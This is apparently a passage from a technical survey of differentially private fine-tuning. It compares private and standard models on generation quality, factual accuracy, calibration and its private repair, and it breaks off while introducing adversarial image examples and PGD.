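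Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the smallest GPT-2 on E2E and got BLEU scores of 61.5 at $\varepsilon=3$, 63.2 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 69.5 without differential privacy.

Private fine-tuning therefore seems to reduce performance more in generation than in classification. GPT-2-XL loses 9% of its BLEU score on DART, while RoBERTa-Large loses under 3% of its accuracy on MNLI, though BLEU and accuracy are different measures, so the two losses are only roughly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that a classifier stays correct as long as the right answer still ranks first, whereas a generative model chooses each word in turn, and an early choice affects all the later ones.

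The evidence that the gap narrows with model size is weaker for generation than it first appears. On E2E, the BLEU gap falls from 4.9 points to 3.7 and then 3.3, but in the last step both models get worse, the standard one by more. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each correct next word, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words. The private model's perplexity on E2E is about 26% above the standard model's at all three sizes, so that gap does not narrow.

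Li and colleagues also tested open conversation with Persona-Chat, a set of dialogues in which each speaker plays an assigned character. At $\varepsilon=8$, DP raised the perplexity of GPT-2 by 27%, of GPT-2-Medium by 25% and of DialoGPT-Medium, a version already trained on conversations, by 18%. Human raters gave DialoGPT's replies an average of 3.09 with DP at $\varepsilon=8$ and 3.26 without, a difference well within the uncertainty of the ratings. At $\varepsilon=3$ the average was 2.82, and replies written by people scored 3.74. The private DialoGPT had a lower perplexity than an older standard model that had won a public competition on this task, 16.8 against 17.5, but the same DialoGPT without DP reached 14.3.

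### Training only a small part of the model

LoRA belongs to a family of methods called parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freeze the pre-trained weights and train a small number of new ones. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $a$ rows and $b$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W=W_0+LR,$$

where $L$ has $a$ rows and $r$ columns, $R$ has $r$ rows and $b$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million entries, while $L$ and $R$ at rank 16 have 32,000 between them. Adapters are small extra layers inside the network. Each one squeezes its input $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function $\tau$, expands the result again and adds it to the input:

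$$A(x)=U(\tau(D(x)))+x.$$

In both cases the new weights start at values that leave the pre-trained model's behaviour unchanged.

Yu and colleagues give several reasons why LoRA should suit DP. Their LoRA version of RoBERTa-Large trained only 0.94% as many weights as the full model, which makes the noise vector about a tenth as long. The noise also cannot change the model in most directions, so it is less likely to erase what the model learned in pre-training. Finally, DP training needs a separate gradient for each example, and LoRA limits these gradients to the new weights. Private LoRA used 6.1 gigabytes of memory and took 271 seconds per pass over SST-2, compared with 27.9 gigabytes and 715 seconds for training all the weights with DP.

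Training fewer weights saves memory and time, but the argument that it also improves accuracy under DP is much weaker. When Yu and colleagues trained every weight of RoBERTa-Base with DP, accuracy on MNLI was only 53.1%, which seemed to confirm that too much noise was the cause. Li and colleagues trained every weight of the same model at a similar privacy guarantee and got 83.3%, about the same as LoRA. Yu and colleagues later attributed their low result to unsuitable settings, including batch size, and to low-precision arithmetic.

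Li and colleagues also cut the memory cost of training all the weights. Clipping needs only the length of each example's gradient, and for a linear layer a program can find that length without ever building the gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla_W\rVert^2=\sum_{s,t}(a_s\cdot a_t)(g_s\cdot g_t).$$

Here $s$ and $t$ range over the positions in the text, $a_s$ is the layer's input at position $s$, and $g_s$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output at that position. Once the lengths are known, a second backward pass computes the sum of the clipped gradients. This method, called ghost clipping, used about a third as much memory as Opacus, a common DP library, and only slightly more than standard training.

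Training fewer weights does not always help under DP. Prefix-tuning trains a set of artificial inputs that precede the real text. Without DP, it reached 68.8 BLEU on E2E, close to the 69.5 from training all of GPT-2, but at $\varepsilon=8$ it fell to 49.3 while full training fell only to 63.2. Li and colleagues got these results after tuning each method's settings on this dataset. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026), however, a compressed variant of LoRA with only 65,600 trained weights did better than ordinary LoRA on newspaper text at $\varepsilon=5$, with a perplexity of 48.7 compared with 53.8. The form of the added weights seems to matter at least as much as their number.

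### Newer methods for RoBERTa-sized models

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, confine the noise much more narrowly. They first fine-tune all the weights for one pass, saving snapshots, and use these to find the 32 or 64 directions in which the weights moved most. In the second stage, they project each example's gradient onto those directions, clip it, add noise there and convert the result back into an update to the full model. For RoBERTa-Base, this shortens the noise vector by a factor of roughly 1,400 to 2,000.

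The results appear to match almost perfectly. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, instead of QQP.

| Task | Standard | Private, $\varepsilon=4$ | Private, $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=4$ covering both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 78.9 |
| IMDB | 94.2 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 65.7 |
| MNLI | 87.8 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 35.8 |

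If the snapshots come from training on the private records, the first stage needs noise as well. When Zheng and colleagues used $\varepsilon=3$ to find the directions and $\varepsilon=1$ for the second stage, accuracy on MNLI fell almost to the level of guessing. They recommend finding the directions on a related public dataset instead. With directions from IMDB, the private model reached 90.1% on SST-2, 4.9 points below the standard model. With directions from SST-2, it reached 90.9% on IMDB, 3.3 points below.

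The headline scores do not match either of these protected versions. They appear to depend on directions learned without noise from the task's own training data. If so, the stated $\varepsilon$ does not cover everything the model learned from those records.

The baselines in the comparison were also unusually weak. Zheng and colleagues used batches of 32 and report 43.3% accuracy on MNLI for private LoRA at $\varepsilon=4$. Five years earlier, Li and colleagues had reached 82.5% with the same model, RoBERTa-Base, at $\varepsilon=3$. They also reached 91.9% on SST-2, which is higher than the score of the version with borrowed directions.

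Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, choose which layers to train. Their analysis of a single noisy step shows what is at stake:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(\theta^{+})]\le F(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla F,g\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,d\,\sigma^2C^2 .$$

$F$ is the error on the private data, measured before and after the step; $g$ is the clipped gradient for the chosen layers; $\eta$ is the learning rate; $\beta$ is a limit on how sharply the slope of $F$ can change; and $d$ is the number of trained weights. Training fewer layers lowers $d$, which reduces the damage from noise in the last term, but it also shrinks $\langle\nabla F,g\rangle$, the useful progress.

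To choose which layers to train without using much of the privacy budget, Sha and colleagues have a commercial language model write artificial examples from general prompts, then use the private data, at $\varepsilon=0.3$, to select and label them. They briefly train candidate sets of layers on these examples while adding the most harmful disturbance that noise of the expected size could cause. The set that performs best under this disturbance is then used for private training. On MNLI with RoBERTa-Large at $\varepsilon=5$, layers chosen this way reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for training every layer. Layers chosen after ordinary noise-free training reached only 73.7%.

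They tested $\varepsilon$ of 1, 5 and 10 on MNLI, QQP, SST-2 and SST-5, a five-grade version of the review task. Averaged over the four tasks, their best variant beat the best competing private method by 0.7 to 1.3 points for RoBERTa-Large and by 0.4 to 2.4 points for OPT-350M, a text-generating model. Some of that advantage comes from OpenAI's commercial model, GPT-4o. On MNLI at $\varepsilon=5$, private LoRA rose from 79.8% to 81.9% when it first trained on artificial examples from GPT-4o, and the new method reached 82.4% with the same examples.

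Sha and colleagues' main comparison includes only private methods, so it does not measure the gap between them and standard fine-tuning. The scores are not comparable to the 90.2% in the first table either, because they used 1,024 training examples per task, and a standard model would also do worse with so few.

### Models with several billion weights

The 2021 experiments used models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and comparisons on larger models have given conflicting results. *When FinTech Meets Privacy* (2025) reports that private versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, and ChatGLM2, with 6 billion, did about as well as fully fine-tuned models on four financial text datasets. Increasing $\varepsilon$ did not always improve the scores, possibly because variation between runs was as large as the effect of the noise.

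*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) contradicts the earlier trend of larger models losing less performance under DP. In its experiments, DP-SGD gave the best balance of privacy and performance on small models and lost more on large ones. The trend is therefore well supported within the RoBERTa family but only tentative beyond it.

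The best training method can also change with DP. *PRISM* (2026) covers LoRA on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at $\varepsilon$ of 3 and 6. The LoRA-RITE optimiser had the best average without DP, but the paper's own method, designed for noisy training, had the best average with it.

The results are less favourable for text that models write freely. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, tuned five language models on three text collections at four privacy levels. They checked the output's length, grammar and vocabulary variety, and found that private tuning made the language worse.

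### Factual accuracy

A sentence with likely wording can score well on BLEU and perplexity and still be false. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private fine-tuning makes a model generate more false statements. They chose GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, because its pre-training data are public and end in 2020. They could therefore pick Wikipedia articles that could not have been in those data, 231 on science and 124 on artificial intelligence (AI). They mixed these with 20,000 other articles and used LoRA to fine-tune the model to write an article from its title, both without DP and with DP at $\varepsilon$ of 8 and 16.

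A private model should not learn a fact that occurs in only one record, so testing it on such facts would be unfair. The AI set therefore includes groups of articles on overlapping subjects. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek appears in an article about the company, another about its chatbot and a page listing uses of the name.

Ramesh and colleagues scored the results with FActScore, an automatic measure of factual precision. A language model, here Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, splits each generated text into short single claims. After a filter removes repetitions, the same model checks every remaining claim against the original article:

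$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{\text{claims that the original article supports}}{\text{all claims in the generated text}} .$$

The measure is strict because it counts a true statement as an error if the article does not contain it. The table shows average scores in percent. The last column covers 250 older articles that were in GPT-J's pre-training data but not in the fine-tuning set.

| Model | New AI articles | New science articles | Older articles |
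|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Private, $\varepsilon=16$ | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Private, $\varepsilon=8$ | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |

The private models trail standard fine-tuning by 2.5 to 6.1 points on the new articles, a large gap given that standard fine-tuning added only 4 to 5 points to the pre-trained model. On science, the private models achieved a little over a third of that improvement. On AI, the model at $\varepsilon=16$ achieved about a fifth and the model at $\varepsilon=8$ achieved none. DP mainly kept GPT-J from learning new facts. It did not damage what the model already knew, since the differences on older articles are negligible.

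Ramesh and colleagues tested these differences in two ways. The first test treated every generated text as a separate observation, and both private models scored significantly lower than the standard model on both subjects. That test overstates the certainty because several texts about one topic are not independent. The second was a paired test that compared the lowest-scoring text from the private model with the lowest-scoring text from the standard model on each topic, which removes the large differences in difficulty between topics. Over 221 science topics, the private models scored about three points lower, and the difference was significant at both privacy levels. Over 118 AI topics, the difference was significant at $\varepsilon=8$ ($p=0.007$) but not at $\varepsilon=16$ ($p=0.079$). Because the paired test uses the worst text on each topic, it reflects bad cases more than typical ones.

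Human judgements support the weakest of these results. Five computer science students checked claims in texts that the standard model and the private model at $\varepsilon=16$ generated on 30 AI topics. Even on the 15 topics where both models had a FActScore of at least 50%, the students found that the original article supported 54% of the standard model's claims and 32% of the private model's. FActScore agreed poorly with the students' judgements, especially on the private model's texts, and may understate the loss of accuracy.

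The false claims were often consistent from one text to the next. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the standard model correctly called it a model but was wrong about its use. Both private models described it as a video game and repeated invented details, such as its types of enemies or the studio behind it.

Texts from the private model at $\varepsilon=16$ often had lower perplexity than texts from the standard model on the same science topic, yet scored lower on facts. A developer who checks only fluency could therefore conclude that private fine-tuning had not reduced quality. Ramesh and colleagues did not run their models on tasks such as MNLI, so the study does not show how large the factual loss would be between two models with equal benchmark accuracy.

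The proposed explanation is that differential privacy spreads probability over more possible next words. On older articles, it did so without much changing which words ranked highest, but on new material the ranking shifted toward wrong words.

In a separate experiment, they trained the small GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes. At $\varepsilon=30$ it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, and at $\varepsilon=13$ or below it learned none. These thresholds probably exaggerate the problem for larger datasets, because the training data contained only 30 facts in 580 sentences per pass, and DP-SGD needs far more noise relative to the signal when data are scarce.

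The training settings leave some doubt about the size of the loss in GPT-J as well. The standard model used batches of 8 and the private models used batches of 4,096, so the standard model made 512 times as many updates per pass over the data. Large batches usually suit DP-SGD, but Ramesh and colleagues list only one configuration for each kind of training, and trying more settings might recover some of the missing facts.

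Applying DP to both pre-training and fine-tuning seems to lower scores more than applying it only to fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues also tested VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion weights whose entire pre-training was private at $\varepsilon=2$. It scored 8.7 points below the similarly sized Gemma 3 on the AI articles and 10.9 points below it on the science articles, although the two models' training data differed.

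## Calibration measurements and their repair

Accuracy is the same whether a model was nearly certain of its wrong answers or close to guessing. A doctor or loan officer who acts on a prediction needs to know how certain the model was. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the probability of its top answer is called its confidence. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the inputs where it is 70% confident.

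The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the $n$ test inputs into $M$ bins by confidence, then compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of inputs in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that the model gets right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the model's average confidence on them. A bin where the model is 95% confident on average but right only 80% of the time has a gap of 0.15. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin.

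A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 80% of inputs and gives every answer a confidence of 80% has an ECE of zero.

### Private and standard models on seven tasks

Zhang and colleagues provide the fullest comparison for fine-tuned models. They trained RoBERTa-Base on the same four text tasks as Li and colleagues, using the same method. For images, they fitted linear probes on CIFAR-10, SUN397 (photographs of 397 kinds of scene) and Food101 (photographs of 101 dishes). All the private models in the table have $\varepsilon=8$.

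| Task | Accuracy, private (%) | Accuracy, standard (%) | ECE, private | ECE, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.8 | 86.4 | 0.166 | 0.070 |
| QNLI | 85.0 | 91.4 | 0.149 | 0.028 |
| QQP | 86.9 | 90.4 | 0.130 | 0.089 |
| SST-2 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| SUN397 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 0.130 | 0.106 |
| Food101 | 75.8 | 82.5 | 0.154 | 0.035 |

The private model has the higher ECE on every task, but the gap varies a lot. On QNLI its ECE is more than five times the standard model's. On CIFAR-10 the two differ by 0.011, which could be due to chance, since the results don't include the spread over repeated runs.

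The private text models are about as overconfident as they could be. A model that was 100% confident in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. On QNLI the private model is wrong on 15.0% of inputs and has an ECE of 0.149, and the other three text tasks are nearly as extreme. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the confidences for MNLI, almost all of which were close to 1. The standard model for QQP also has this problem, with an error rate of 9.6% and an ECE of 0.089. The standard models for the other text tasks and all the image models have ECEs well below their error rates.

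### How clipping can produce overconfidence

A small example shows how clipping, the cap that DP-SGD puts on each example's gradient, could do this. Suppose a model is right on 80% of inputs and gives every answer the same confidence $p$. Under the usual training loss, each right answer pulls the score behind $p$ upward with strength $1-p$, and each wrong answer pulls it downward with strength $p$. Training settles where the pulls balance:

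$$0.8\,(1-p)=0.2\,p,\qquad\text{so } p=0.8 .$$

The model ends up calibrated because wrong answers, though rarer, pull harder. Now clip every pull at 0.1. At $p=0.8$ the wrong answers' pull drops from 0.8 to 0.1 and the right answers' pull drops from 0.2 to 0.1. Each answer now counts equally, the right ones outnumber the wrong ones four to one, and the confidence rises. It stops rising only when the right answers' pull has become very weak:

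$$0.8\,(1-p)=0.2\times0.1,\qquad\text{so } p=0.975 .$$

The model is still right on 80% of inputs but is now 97.5% confident, which gives an ECE of 0.175. Adding zero-mean noise would not move the balance point, because the noise pushes up as often as down. This is a simplified illustration, since in a real network the clipping norm applies to the gradient over all the trained weights, and the length of that gradient depends on the input as well as the size of the mistake.

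The experiments support this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues first trained a two-input logistic regression classifier on 10,000 artificial points from two overlapping groups. Raising the clipping norm from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, with $\varepsilon$ fixed, improved calibration substantially and hardly changed accuracy. With RoBERTa on MNLI, raising the clipping norm lowered the ECE only slightly, but removing clipping while keeping the noise lowered it greatly and raised accuracy. Training without clipping has no privacy guarantee, so this last result helps identify the cause but does not provide a remedy.

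### Could lower accuracy or regularization explain it?

The private models are all less accurate than the standard model, which might explain their worse calibration, since less accurate models tend to be worse calibrated. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MNLI. They trained private models at several values of $\varepsilon$ and found that ECE fell linearly as accuracy rose. Extending this trend to the standard model's accuracy gives a much higher ECE than the standard model had. They also stopped standard training early, when the model's accuracy was within one point of the private model's, and most of the calibration gap remained.

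DP-SGD might also act as a regularizer, something that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. To test this, the researchers trained standard models on MNLI with three common regularizers: weight decay (which shrinks the weights), dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), and stopping after fewer passes over the data. With one exception, these models had an ECE between 0.029 and 0.063. The strongest dropout setting lowered accuracy to 83.8%, only one point above the private model, but its ECE was 0.063, compared with the private model's 0.166. Ordinary regularization can therefore lower accuracy without causing the same overconfidence.

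The exception comes from a single run that appears three times in the regularizer table. The rows for a weight decay of 0.1, a dropout rate of 0.1 and eight passes over the data all show an accuracy of 86.8% and an ECE of 0.187, because these are the default settings, according to the paper's appendix. Taken at face value, the run means that a standard model with default settings was worse calibrated than the private one.

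The MNLI ECE of 0.187 is also hard to explain as overconfidence. A model that is right on 86.8% of inputs and overconfident in every bin can have an ECE of at most 0.132, so the higher figure would require substantial underconfidence in some bins. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same run on SciTail, a set of science questions, its ECE was 0.084, in line with the other models. An error in the MNLI figure is plausible. Either way, the standard model's ECE depends heavily on its settings, and the 0.070 in the main comparison is one value from a wide range.

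Two further experiments make memorisation and unusually clear-cut labels less likely explanations. Standard networks often become overconfident by memorising, which leaves them calibrated on their training data but not on new data. The private QNLI model had a high ECE on both. In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of 60% of the MNLI training examples with one of the three classes at random. A third of the replacements matched the original label by chance, so about 60% of all examples kept their original label, and even an ideal model could be at most 60% confident about these labels. The private model still gave confidences near 100%.

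### Correcting the confidence after training

If a model is too confident across the board, a developer can correct its confidence without retraining it. A classifier first computes a list of scores $z$, one for each class, and a function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$ before that step:

$$\text{softmax}(z/T).$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. Platt scaling uses

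$$\text{softmax}(Wz+b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of numbers. It can correct different classes by different amounts, but it can also change which class ranks first.

Finding good values of $T$, or of $W$ and $b$, takes labelled examples, and these come from the same sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the correction private as well:

1. Split the data at random, with 90% for training and 10% for recalibration.
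2. Train the model on the larger part with DP-SGD.
3. Freeze the model and fit the correction on the smaller part, again with DP-SGD and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

The total privacy loss stays at the original $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, because each record is in only one part. A record in the smaller part influences only the correction, which has its own guarantee. A record in the larger part influences the model, but fitting the correction does not use that record, so the model's guarantee still holds. This argument works only if the split does not depend on what the records contain. The researchers also fixed the number of recalibration passes in advance, because tuning it could leak information.

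The table shows the ECE at $\varepsilon=8$ before and after the correction.

| Task | Private, uncorrected | Private, temperature scaling | Private, Platt scaling | Standard, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| QNLI | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| QQP | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.089 |
| SST-2 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.079 |
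| SUN397 | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.104 | 0.106 |
| Food101 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.035 |

The paper's headline result is an average 3.1-fold fall in ECE. This matches the average over both methods and all seven tasks. The average fall is about 2.3-fold for temperature scaling and 3.9-fold for Platt scaling. A few large ratios, such as 7.5-fold for Platt scaling on CIFAR-10, raise the overall average. Zhang and colleagues also report an average percentage reduction of 58%, which is equivalent to a 2.4-fold fall.

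The noise in the correction step had almost no effect on calibration. Fitting the temperature without DP changed the ECE by no more than 0.0001 on any task. Training on only 90% of the data did more harm, but the largest loss in accuracy was about one point, on SUN397.

Platt scaling is less reliable when there are many classes. On SUN397 at $\varepsilon=3$, the ECE was 0.281 before recalibration, 0.283 after Platt scaling, and 0.018 after temperature scaling. A likely reason is that with more classes, DP-SGD has to fit more values and adds noise to each one. A full matrix $W$ has 9 entries for the three classes of MNLI but 157,609 for the 397 classes of SUN397.

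It is also unclear whether Platt scaling changed the accuracy. Platt scaling can alter predictions, but the published accuracies for the two methods are identical on all seven tasks. These figures may be the accuracies of the underlying model before correction.

### Whether the repaired models match standard ones

After Platt scaling, the private model has a lower ECE than the standard one on five of the seven tasks. But Zhang and colleagues did not recalibrate the standard models, so this does not show that the two match on equal terms. Standard networks are often overconfident too, and the same correction works on them. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), for instance, temperature scaling brings a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 much closer to perfect calibration.

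In the regularizer experiment, excluding the repeated default run, seven of the eight regularized standard models had a lower ECE on MNLI than the repaired private model's 0.049. Most of them were near 0.03, and none had been recalibrated. So private recalibration brings the ECE into the range of ordinary standard models, but a standard model tuned or corrected for calibration would probably still do better on MNLI.

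The correction also carries over only partly to new kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues tested the MNLI-trained models on other collections of sentence pairs. On SciTail, Platt scaling lowered the private model's ECE from 0.217 to 0.109, below the uncorrected standard model's 0.135. On HANS, a set designed to catch models that judge sentence pairs by shared words, it lowered the private model's ECE from 0.479 to 0.348, still above the standard model's 0.269. All the models did badly on HANS, and the private one was right on only 52% of the pairs. A hospital that recalibrates a model on its own patients would therefore have to check its calibration again before using it elsewhere.

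### Changing the training instead

Before private recalibration, two groups tried to prevent the overconfidence during training. Bu, Wang and Long (2021) proposed global clipping in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. This method discards every gradient longer than a limit $Z$ and multiplies the others by the same factor, $C/Z$, where $C$ is the clipping norm. No gradient ends up longer than $C$, so the same noise gives the same privacy guarantee.

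In the 80% example, setting $Z=1$ would shrink the pulls from right and wrong answers by the same proportion, so they would balance at $p=0.8$ again. A large $Z$ shrinks the useful signal while the noise stays the same size, but a small $Z$ discards the longest gradients, which often come from the examples the model gets most wrong.

Bu and colleagues support the method with an analysis of how the training loss $L$ changes when the steps are infinitely small and each one uses the whole dataset:

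$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\,r\,H\,K\,r^{\top}.$$

Here $r$ lists how the loss changes with each prediction, $H$ is a matrix that measures how much training on one example changes the prediction for another, and $K$ is a diagonal matrix of the examples' clipping factors. Without clipping, $K$ is the identity matrix, and the loss always falls if $H$ is positive definite, meaning that $rHr^{\top}$ is positive for every nonzero $r$. Ordinary clipping gives the examples different factors, so $HK$ may not be positive definite and the loss can rise. Under global clipping, $K$ is a single number times the identity, so the loss falls steadily to zero, provided that $Z$ is large enough to discard nothing and the loss is convex in the predictions. The noise drops out of the equation in this limit.

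The theorem does not explain good calibration, however, because zero training loss under the usual classification loss would mean complete confidence on every training example. Bu and colleagues point instead to a similarity between global clipping and Bayesian training methods, which are designed to represent uncertainty. The evidence for better calibration comes mainly from their experiments.

For a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.139 without DP, 0.200 with ordinary clipping and 0.033 with global clipping. Accuracy was 61.3%, 47.6% and 43.5%, respectively, so the best-calibrated model was the least accurate. The paper's only fine-tuning test used BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. It trained about 7 million of BERT's 108 million weights at $\varepsilon=1.25$ and switched to global clipping for the last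 5% of the steps. The switch lowered the ECE from 0.220 to 0.176 and accuracy from 74.1% to 73.1%. The standard model's ECE was 0.130.

The other early proposal, Knolle, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics*, adapts a Bayesian method that adds noise to each training step so that the weights wander among plausible solutions. Since DP-SGD adds noise anyway, the two fit together easily. Knolle and colleagues tied the noise multiplier to the learning rate $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ and a constant $\tau$, called the temperature (unrelated to the $T$ above):

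$$\sigma_t=\sqrt{2\alpha_t\tau}.$$

The learning rate shrinks over time, so the noise does too, and the later steps reveal more. They therefore computed the Gaussian DP value $\mu_t$ of each step separately and combined the values as $\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\dots}$. They also added a little noise to each gradient before clipping it, which earlier work had suggested to reduce the bias from clipping.

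Their fine-tuning test used chest X-rays of children, labelled as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. They trained two new layers on top of a frozen network pre-trained on ImageNet, at $\varepsilon=6$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$. DP-SGD had an ECE of 0.179 and their method 0.083, at almost the same accuracy (78.3% and 78.6%). The standard model had a lower ECE (0.053) and a higher accuracy (85.7%) than either. They did not separate the effect of the extra noise before clipping from that of the shrinking learning rate, so it is unclear which helped.

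Neither method did as well when Zhang and colleagues tried them on their seven tasks. Global clipping lowered the ECE on all three image tasks, for example from 0.154 to 0.102 on Food101, but it also lowered accuracy on SUN397 by six points. It made almost no difference on the text tasks. The Langevin method had a higher ECE than ordinary DP-SGD on all seven tasks and was 7 to 11 points less accurate. This comparison may be unfair to the Langevin method, because Zhang and colleagues used the settings that Knolle and colleagues had suggested for their own, quite different experiments. Private temperature and Platt scaling had a lower ECE than both alternatives on every task at $\varepsilon=8$, with little loss of accuracy.

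### Results from 2025 and 2026

The four more recent studies described here address parts of the question, but none compares private with standard fine-tuning. Only one concerns fine-tuning, and it does not use DP. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on GLUE, a benchmark that includes all four text tasks above, and found that models trained with LoRA were as well calibrated as models with all their weights trained, and better calibrated on some tasks. A developer who chooses LoRA to save memory therefore need not expect worse calibration in the standard model. Whether the same holds under DP is a separate question, since the private text models with extreme overconfidence had all their weights trained.

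Two papers measure private training from scratch on small image networks. Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, adjust the clipping norm during training according to a statistic of the weights. Across eight private optimisers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ECE ranged from 0.030 to 0.035 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and from 0.020 to 0.023 at $\varepsilon=8$. Their own method had the lowest ECE each time, but its lead over the runner-up was much smaller than the variation between runs. At $\varepsilon=8$ it was wrong on 2.2% of the digits, and its ECE of 0.020 was close to the 0.022 it would have had if it were fully confident in every prediction. They write that all the private methods are worse calibrated than non-private training, but they give no ECE for a non-private model.

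Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-IVON-GRADSQ*, return to the Bayesian approach. Their optimiser learns an average and a variance for each weight, which provides an estimate of the model's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, when privacy was weak or moderate, it produced better-calibrated models than DP-SGD and DP-Adam, a private version of the popular optimiser Adam. Under strong privacy, ECE rose more sharply with their optimiser than with the other two, especially with small batches.

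The variance depends on the squared gradient, which contains the privacy noise. Jamoussi and colleagues therefore subtract the noise's known variance and replace negative results with zero:

$$\hat v=\max\!\left(\tilde g^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2C^2}{B^2},\,0\right),$$

where $\tilde g$ is the noisy average gradient and $B$ the batch size. They suspect that late in training, when gradients are small, this gives zero for many weights and leaves the optimiser with little information about uncertainty. If so, noise can damage calibration too, at least in a method that estimates its uncertainty from noisy gradients.

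Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025) study only the repair in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*. They trained models without DP across many simulated users' devices, then recalibrated them with a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ for each user's data. They measured a stricter form of ECE that averages the gaps over all classes instead of using only the top answer. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered this error from 8.1% to 4.4% and a method based on bins lowered it to 3.1%, while a more flexible correction using a small neural network raised it to 10.0%. Temperature scaling was the most dependable method over seven datasets.

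Maddock and colleagues attribute this to its having only one parameter for the noise to disturb. That could also explain why Platt scaling failed on SUN397. They also found that, even without privacy noise, corrections with a separate term for each class could lower accuracy when users had very different data. This is another reason to doubt that Platt scaling preserves accuracy.

Recalibration may also fail to help systems that pass a case to a person when the model is unsure. These systems work only if the model is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong. With two classes, dividing the scores by $T$ lowers every confidence but keeps the inputs in the same order, so the system would pass on the same cases as before. Rabanser, Thudi and Thakurta (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, found that DP weakens a model's ability to abstain on inputs it would get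 wrong, beyond its effect on accuracy. Private models could match the performance of non-private ones only by answering considerably fewer inputs as $\varepsilon$ fell.

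## Tests with adversarial inputs

Someone who knows an image classifier's weights can make it give a wrong answer by changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. DP does not guarantee protection against these attacks, because it places no limit on how the model reacts to new inputs. But clipping and noise change what the network learns, so they could make it easier or harder to fool.

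Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. An adversarial example is an image $x+p$ with

$$f(x+p)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad \lVert p\rVert\le\gamma ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the attack magnitude. There are two common ways to measure the size of $p$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a magnitude of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to four levels. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly would move each one by about 2.3 levels, but the attacker may also concentrate it on a few pixels.

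Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the allowed magnitude. Researchers can't test every change, so they run a particular attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This can overestimate robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded on more images.

The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD):

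1. Start from the original image, or from a random point close to it.
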